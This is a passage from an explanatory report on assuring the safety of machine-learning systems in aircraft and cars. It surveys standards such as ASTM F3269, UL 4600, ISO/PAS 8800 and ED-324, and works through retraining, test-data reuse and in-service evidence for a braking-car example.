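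Machine learning was not central in eight of the workshop's eleven case studies, so there is even less experience with cases that include a neural network. The workshop's list of future results places standard templates for evidence within the next ten years, reusable patterns for safety cases ten to twenty years away, and broad acceptance by regulators more than twenty years away.

### What do standards accept?

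Aviation already has a standard for pairing an unproven function with a proven fallback. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), from the international standards organisation ASTM, offers run-time assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function during its design. ASTM lists this edition as active.

The ASTM standard moves the burden of proof from the network to the parts of the run-time assurance system, which must meet the level of assurance set by the safety assessment. As with any Simplex design, a network that also measures the distance the switch uses needs separate evidence.

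For cars, *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) compares how nine standards and regulations cover five weaknesses of neural networks: poor performance in unfamiliar situations, heavy computing needs, decisions that are hard to explain, physically implausible outputs, and sensitivity to small input changes. ISO 26262, the established standard for the safety of car electronics, covers none of them.

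Two newer documents deal with machine learning directly:

- **UL 4600** is a standard for autonomous vehicles that is built around the safety case. Pavlitska and colleagues find that it addresses all five weaknesses and requires rigorous justification of safety claims.
- **ISO/PAS 8800** covers AI in road vehicles. They consider it the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning. Its recommendations include redundancy, robustness tests and adding varied examples to the training data.

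Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that the nine documents, even together, do not fully cover the weaknesses of neural networks. A manufacturer that follows them still has to build its own argument for safety. For the braking car, rigorously justifying the 6.5% would require evidence that the simulated errors resemble those on the road.

European aviation rules for AI are still being developed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides AI systems into four levels. At the lowest, AI only helps to gather and analyse information, while at the highest, which EASA calls "advanced automation", it may operate with little or no human intervention. In 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply these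 general specifications to the rules for individual areas of aviation.

The industry is writing a more technical standard. SAE International and EUROCAE, which develop aviation standards, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. By August 2025 it had published a statement of concerns and a list of terms (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). Its main document, ED-324 or ARP6983, covers the development and certification of aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft that August, when the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026.

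EUROCAE's *WG-114* working group web page lists further documents with target dates up to June 2027. One covers gaps in ED-324 for reinforcement learning, so the main standard alone is unlikely to settle how to certify a controller that learned by trial and error.

### Cost, skills and retraining

Writing a requirement in restricted English takes less training than proving it. Farrell et al. chose Dafny partly because it resembles Python, and they found it accessible to colleagues without a background in formal methods. But finding the invariants for a proof often took an experienced user, and some error messages were unclear. It helped that their team included both formal methods researchers and engineers, and that they could divide the software into separate components and make small changes to it. A company that buys a finished perception system from a supplier may not be free to change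 it.

There is also the work of keeping the evidence in order. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, recommend tools that automatically trace each result through the system's life, so that engineers don't have to collect everything again for the safety case. Tracing is especially useful after a change, because it identifies the claims that need new evidence:

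| Change to the car | Claims to check again |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer retrains the network | The network's error rate and the monitor's miss rate |
| The manufacturer fits weaker brakes | The stopping distance, and the 5 m limit if the braking point stays the same |
| The manufacturer makes the monitor less sensitive | The monitor's miss rate |
| The car goes on sale in a snowy country | Every claim except the one about the controller's program |

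The monitor's miss rate appears in the first row, even though the monitor stays the same, because retraining may remove the sudden jumps that the monitor catches and leave the constant overestimates that it misses. The network would then make fewer errors, but the monitor would miss a larger share of them.

If a test driver manages 20 approaches an hour, 3,000 approaches take 150 hours and 45,000 take 2,250. Repeating this after every update would be very expensive. Engineers can avoid most of the driving by storing the camera images with the true gaps and running the new network on them. This is valid for images recorded before the car starts to brake, because until then the network's estimates don't affect what the camera records.

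But the recordings become weaker evidence if engineers use them to choose between networks. Suppose they train 20 versions, each of which makes a large error in 1 of every 1,000 approaches. Each version has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 recorded approaches without such an error. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%. The engineers would then release a version whose test record makes it look better than it is. To avoid this, they need to keep some recordings for a final test and replace them regularly.

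Cars in service can supply new test data. After stopping in front of an obstacle, a car can measure the remaining distance and add how far it has driven since it took each earlier image. The sum is the true distance to the obstacle at the time of that image, so the manufacturer can find large errors in the distance estimates even when they did not cause a collision. Farrell and colleagues suggest using such operating data to keep the safety case up to date.

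The manufacturer should decide in advance which results would lead it to reject a claim. Suppose it claims that the network makes a large error in at most 1 in 1,000 approaches. The cars should then record no more than about 10 large errors in 10,000 approaches in service. If they record 25, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation, and the manufacturer would have to make the cars brake earlier or drive more slowly until it has a better network.
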